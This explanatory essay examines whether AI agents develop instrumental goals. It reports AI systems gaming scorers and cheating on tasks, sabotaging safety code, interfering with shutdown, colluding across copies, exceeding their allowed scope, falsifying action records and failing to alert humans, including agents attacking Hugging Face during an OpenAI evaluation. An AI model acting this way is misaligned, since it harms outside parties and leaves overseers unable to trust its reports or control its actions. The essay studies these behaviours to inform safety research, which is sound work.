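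The developer can reverse this by giving 1 point for a correct report that the task is impossible and 0 for cheating. Each honest attempt then gets +0.38 and the cheating one gets −2.65. But the developer has to know that the task is impossible, or at least notice the cheating. In a simple model, overreaching on an impossible task pays on average when

*s* > *r* + *d* × *P*

where *s* is the chance that the overreach earns a full point, *r* is the reward for stopping honestly, *d* is the chance that the developer detects the overreach, and *P* is the penalty. If stopping earns nothing and nobody is watching, the right-hand side is zero, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance is worth taking.

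When OpenAI re-examined a training run behind one of its research models, it found that attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code, and to probe the limits of the available tools, had become more common during the run and that training had reinforced them. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its reasoning, the agent had briefly considered whether this was allowed.

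### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave in other ways. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to do things that it had not been rewarded for: it cooperated with malicious users in tests, hid its aims behind a show of good behaviour, and, when asked to work on code for safety research, tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

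In the study's most informative test, the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable. The model cheated just as readily, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards were the same under both sets of instructions, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of breaking rules only when cheating was against the rules. The study was designed to produce cheating, so it shows that cheating can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

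### One model, three time horizons

Cheating also makes it hard to say how capable a model is. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The model's 50% time horizon depends on how one scores those attempts:

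| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. Even at one doubling every four and a half months, that would be more than a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

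The middle interval is wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks. This is consistent with a model overreaching where honest work is least likely to succeed, though long tasks also offer more chances to cheat. METR also says that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the cheating rate.

### The shutdown experiments

Staying switched on is the best-known instrumental goal. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested for it in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Models worked through a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, they received a warning that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When it was explicitly instructed to allow itself to be shut down, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

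Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would make finishing them impossible. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting.

Palisade's follow-up paper later in 2025 covered more models and versions of the prompt. Some models interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, in one case 97% of the time. The rate depended heavily on how clear and strong the instruction to allow shutdown was.

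The DeepMind reply gives a good reason not to see a survival instinct in these results, because a model that valued its own survival would have little reason to care which instruction came first. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct. He argued that an agent will resist being switched off because it can't finish its task otherwise, and a model that interferes with a shutdown to get through some maths problems is a mild example of this. The experiments do count against the stronger expectation that such resistance would be hard to overcome, since one clear sentence was enough to stop it in o3.

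### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents leaving their tasks happened in July 2026. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They reached dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

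Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

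Most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw. They therefore looked for a way to pass off a cheat as a real solution, and hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag, without the attack.

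METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Most had more than one motive:

| What the agent was interested in | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| The scorer: its code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Whatever it might come across | 44 |
| Doing a job that another agent had assigned | 25 |
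| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. AI agents made these classifications, and METR had no time to check them carefully. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR couldn't rule out that the model had given a misleading picture.

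The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would manipulate a real person. These objections rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human and none tried to.

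The 700 agents that attacked did not decide independently. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Most of these 533 had already looked for ways to cheat, so they were not a random sample, but they also copied each other. One agent stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO".

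This is some evidence against Drexler's view that AI systems would find it hard to conspire. In another heading of his report, he describes collusion as "fragile and easily disrupted". OpenAI accidentally disrupted it on 6 July, when repairs to its systems erased the agents' earlier messages, but the agents were exchanging messages again two days later. Their cooperation was far from perfect, since some ignored requests to pause and others overwrote their neighbours' work. Drexler also assumed that the systems would differ from one another, but nearly all of these agents were copies of one model.

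### How often it happens

An incident of this size is weak evidence of how often a single agent oversteps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published more useful figures after an incident in one of its own cybersecurity tests on 28 July. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 of the runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, so an average over the seven models is a poor estimate for any one of them.

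In the worst case, an agent tried to get a software project's maintainers to run malicious code. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that the agent altered earlier records and considered continuing under another identity when someone questioned its actions. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

AISI had made overreach easier. Its *Incident Report* says that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It is less clear what the agents knew about the rules. Citing AISI's technical report, the law firm Pinsent Masons says that nobody had explicitly told them what they must not do on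 the internet. But OpenAI said that the test prompt prohibited the two actions its own model took. If the agents had no explicit limits, some of the 19 actions show poor judgement more than disobedience.

The 8% and 3.5% rates don't describe everyday use. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that using the public ChatGPT's instructions and scaffold could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. But in late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned RL run until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

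### Three explanations

These cases look similar but could have quite different causes. An agent may be pursuing its assigned task and ignoring the limits. It may have learned in training to seek whatever gets a high score. Or it may have lasting goals of its own and be using the task to pursue them. These explanations differ most in what they imply the agent will do after the task ends.

| Explanation | What the agent should do once its task ends |
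| --- | --- |
| Pursuit of the task without its limits | Stop, because it has no further use for the access it gained |
| Learned reward-seeking | Stop as soon as nothing can change the score, but continue if it can still influence the scorer |
| Lasting goals of its own | Try to keep its access, prepare for later runs and hide from people who might interfere |

In OpenAI's first account of the July attack, the agents acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. A reader of an essay by one of the outside investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, similarly suggested that a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence the evaluator. Pursuit of the task explains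 why impossible tasks dominated the discussions, and why o3 stopped resisting shutdown once the instructions were clear.

It doesn't explain why the agents focused so much on the scorer. An agent trying only to break into its target would have stopped when it found that this couldn't be done. These agents had the flag and kept working for days because they expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI calls this metagaming, where a model tries to get a higher reward by reasoning about how its developers test or train it. Some agents also worked on falsifying the record of their actions, and METR found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts. In the reasoning METR saw about this, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer, never people.

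Reward-seeking explains these facts better than caring about the task does, but the two are hard to separate here. The instructions said that other approaches would fail, so the agents understood passing the scorer as part of the task. A cleaner experiment would tell an agent, truthfully, that a fault in the scorer will pass any submission. An agent that cares about the task should still try to solve it, while one that cares only about the score should submit at once.

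Some agents also gave up their chance of a good score. They took part in experiments that could crash their run, or arranged for the others to receive information about the scorer after they themselves had shut down. One noted that it would never see the result and called the act altruistic. A pure reward-seeker has no reason to do this. Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose, but one still had a very large budget left when the others talked it into ending its run. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of communicating came from training in which it had taught agents to work together. Such training could also have taught them to help each other, whether or not helping improved their own scores.

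Shah expected an RL agent's goals to reach only to the end of its episode. In July, the cooperating agents worked towards results that would come after their own runs had ended, and one passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. Written instructions had allowed many short-lived copies of Claude to finish the Bun port, a long project that a person had chosen, and the July agents' messages did the same for a project that no person had chosen. A group of agents can therefore pursue a goal for days without any member having a goal that lasts that long.

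There is less evidence for lasting goals. Some agents volunteered to crash, which agents that believed in their own long-term importance should not have done. The agents stayed focused on the scorer and became less interested in Hugging Face as their search there turned up nothing useful. When Hugging Face cut off access, some agents waited, and another told the rest that the credentials no longer worked. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, though some agents put harmless-looking labels on malicious files.

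But nobody observed what agents do when they have finished a task and still have time and access, which is where the three explanations differ most. An agent shuts down when it submits its answer, and on 12 July many of the runs stopped at the same time for reasons METR couldn't determine. METR didn't study how the remaining agents behaved at the end of their runs, and its investigation excluded the week after 13 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems. A developer could safely run the missing test by letting an agent finish its task in a sealed environment, leaving it with unused time and access, and recording what it does.

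### What this means for the predictions

- **Capable pursuit of a goal produces instrumental goals (Omohundro and Bostrom): partly borne out.** Agents sought credentials, internet access and control of other systems without anyone asking them to, and 66 of the 100 that METR examined showed interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. They did this in pursuit of bounded tasks, which Drexler had hoped would give them no reason to. But an agent that can't finish its task always has something to gain from more resources, even if the result it wants is small. The evidence for self-preservation is much weaker, because o3 accepted shutdown when the instructions were clear and some of the July agents ended their own runs.
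- **Stronger optimization for bounded tasks will reduce off-task behaviour (Drexler): contradicted for the training that OpenAI used, not yet testable for the training he had in mind.** Overreach increased during OpenAI's training run. Optimization did make the agents more focused, but on the score, and the score left out the harm they did along the way. Drexler had also said that optimized systems would have no time to spare, whereas the most active agents in July had budgets that lasted for days. His claim assumes that developers count resources and side effects in the score. OpenAI now says it is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task and reward it for stopping when the task is broken. If overreach keeps falling as developers train harder against such graders, he will have been right about the mechanism.
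- **The RL agents of 2019 gave no reason to expect a sudden betrayal (Shah): borne out.** Shah argued that those agents repeated what had worked before and coped badly with anything new, whereas a betrayal of this kind is by definition something that has never happened before. Nothing since has shown that he misjudged them. His reason doesn't carry over to the agents of 2026, which invented ways of working together that nobody had taught them. Even so, the July attack was not a sudden betrayal. Agents had been leaving each other messages in training since May, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this weeks before the attack. METR, writing about GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack, found it partly reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse tendencies too. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they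 might only have learned to avoid detection.
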